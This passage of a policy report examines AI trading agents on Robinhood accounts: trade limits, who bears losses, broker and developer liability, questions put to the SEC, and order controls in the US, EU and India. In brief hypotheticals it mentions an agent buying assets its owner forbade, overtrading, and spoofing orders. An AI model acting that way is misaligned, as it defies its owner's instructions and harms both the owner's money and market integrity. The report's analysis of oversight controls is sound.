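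Exempting all sales from the limits solves most of this problem but creates a smaller one. In the $10,000 account, the agent's swap on day 6 would have become a sale with no matching purchase. If this happened every day, the account would slowly turn into cash. A better exemption covers only sales that close a whole position, sales triggered by existing stops, and anything the owner sells by hand.

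The earlier evidence on automation complacency suggests that limits may also encourage owners to stop monitoring, though none of those studies tested trading limits. A limit that has never blocked an order looks the same as one that doesn't work, as the 24 unprotected positions show. The owner can test a limit by requesting a small trade that it should block.

These objections apply less to a leverage cap than to automatic selling. A cap set before the agent buys anything rarely forces a sale or blocks an exit, and it prevents the losses that would be hardest to recover from. Automatic selling is more debatable because its value depends on what prices do next.

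### What Robinhood's customers agree to

Limits reduce losses but don't eliminate them. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades, and Robinhood takes no responsibility for losses that result from the agent's decisions. The account is self-directed, meaning the broker carries out the customer's choices without advising on them. Robinhood's overview states that "all investment decisions are yours" even when an agent places the orders. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

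InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which the company expects will help resolve disputes. The comparison could show that an agent bought something its owner had forbidden, but it would show much less if the instruction was "Just make money". Even clear proof that the agent violated its instructions doesn't entitle the customer to compensation under the terms described here.

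Robinhood's *Friday Agent Agreement* sets similar terms for what appears to be one of the company's own agents. The agreement covers testing in a live account. It makes the customer "solely responsible" for all activity in that account and advises customers not to deposit more than they are prepared to lose.

### Which duties the broker keeps

A broker's legal duties don't depend only on its contract with the customer. Regulation Best Interest, the main US rule on how brokers treat retail customers, applies when a broker recommends a trade or a strategy. If a customer uses an outside agent, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. Robinhood also tells customers not to take its sample prompts as recommendations.

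If that argument succeeds, the rule won't protect a customer whose agent overtrades. The regulators' turnover and cost ratios wouldn't help much either, because they are meant for trades that a broker recommended or controlled. The broker still has to seek the best price reasonably available, keep records and protect customers' data, no matter who chose the trade.

FINRA hasn't created separate rules for AI agents. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* makes clear that its existing rules still apply when brokers use generative AI. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and how to restrict its behaviour. This guidance covers agents that brokers use in their own business and doesn't specify how much a broker must do about an agent the customer connects. In December 2026 FINRA urged brokers to tighten their AI controls for the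 coming year, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

The developer's legal position is even less clear. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, ask whether an autonomous agent gives "investment advice" in the legal sense. If it does, the adviser could be the company that built the agent, the platform that lets it trade or the firm that licenses it to customers. The lawyers expect the SEC to decide case by case, possibly after years of litigation.

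An agent might also break the law, for example by spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. Because the offence depends on intent, it is unclear whom regulators could hold liable when a model places and cancels the orders. The same lawyers read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that the customer is responsible for an agent's legal violations as well as its losses.

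### Thirteen questions to the SEC

On 23 June 2026 a group of Democrats in Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC has required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, or procedures for approving trades. They also asked whether a broker loses any of its duties when the customer chooses an outside agent, and what liability AI developers bear. Other questions were whether similar agents could herd and whether the SEC has assessed the risk of agents acting on false or manipulated information. The final question was whether Congress needs to pass new laws.

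The SEC had published no reply to the letter by 13 August, according to the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026). The delay isn't very revealing, because the letter was only a request and its signatories belonged to the minority party.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had already given a partial answer in a speech in May. According to the blog post's summary, his principle is that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. But it is hard to say who deploys a tool when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two. The principle applies more easily to the agents that Robinhood added to its own app in September, since the broker offers those itself. A customer's legal position could therefore depend on which of the two products they use, even if the same model makes the same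 trade.

SEC Chairman Atkins doesn't favour an entirely new set of rules for AI. *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* lists four areas where he sees room for new rules, including how the legal definition of a broker applies to software that people use to trade. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* cites the SEC's response to electronic trading systems in the late 1990s as a precedent for flexibility. The SEC let those systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the heavier rules for stock exchanges.

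### Order controls in the US, the EU and India

Regulators already require hard limits on some automated trading. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar market to have systems that reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or duplication of earlier ones. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken this rule. The rule protects brokers and markets, but an agent could still lose most of a $10,000 account through small, correctly priced orders that the broker would have no reason to reject.

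EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets more detailed rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to a market. They must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders in an emergency. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, a control that closely resembles the trigger described earlier. These duties apply to firms, so a private customer who writes a trading program doesn't have to meet them.

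In February 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, issued a circular specifically on retail customers' algorithms. It required brokers to obtain the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer and to mark its orders with an identifier. Exchanges must be able to stop all orders that carry a particular identifier. If customers can't see an algorithm's logic or reproduce its decisions, its provider has to register as a research analyst and keep a report on the strategy. This requirement would seem to apply to a language-model agent sold to the public.

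SEBI requires customers who write their own trading programs to register them only if the programs send orders above a set rate per second. An agent that trades a few times a day would fall far below that rate, however large its positions. SEBI also makes brokers responsible for handling customers' complaints about algorithmic trading, so an Indian customer at least knows which company has to respond.
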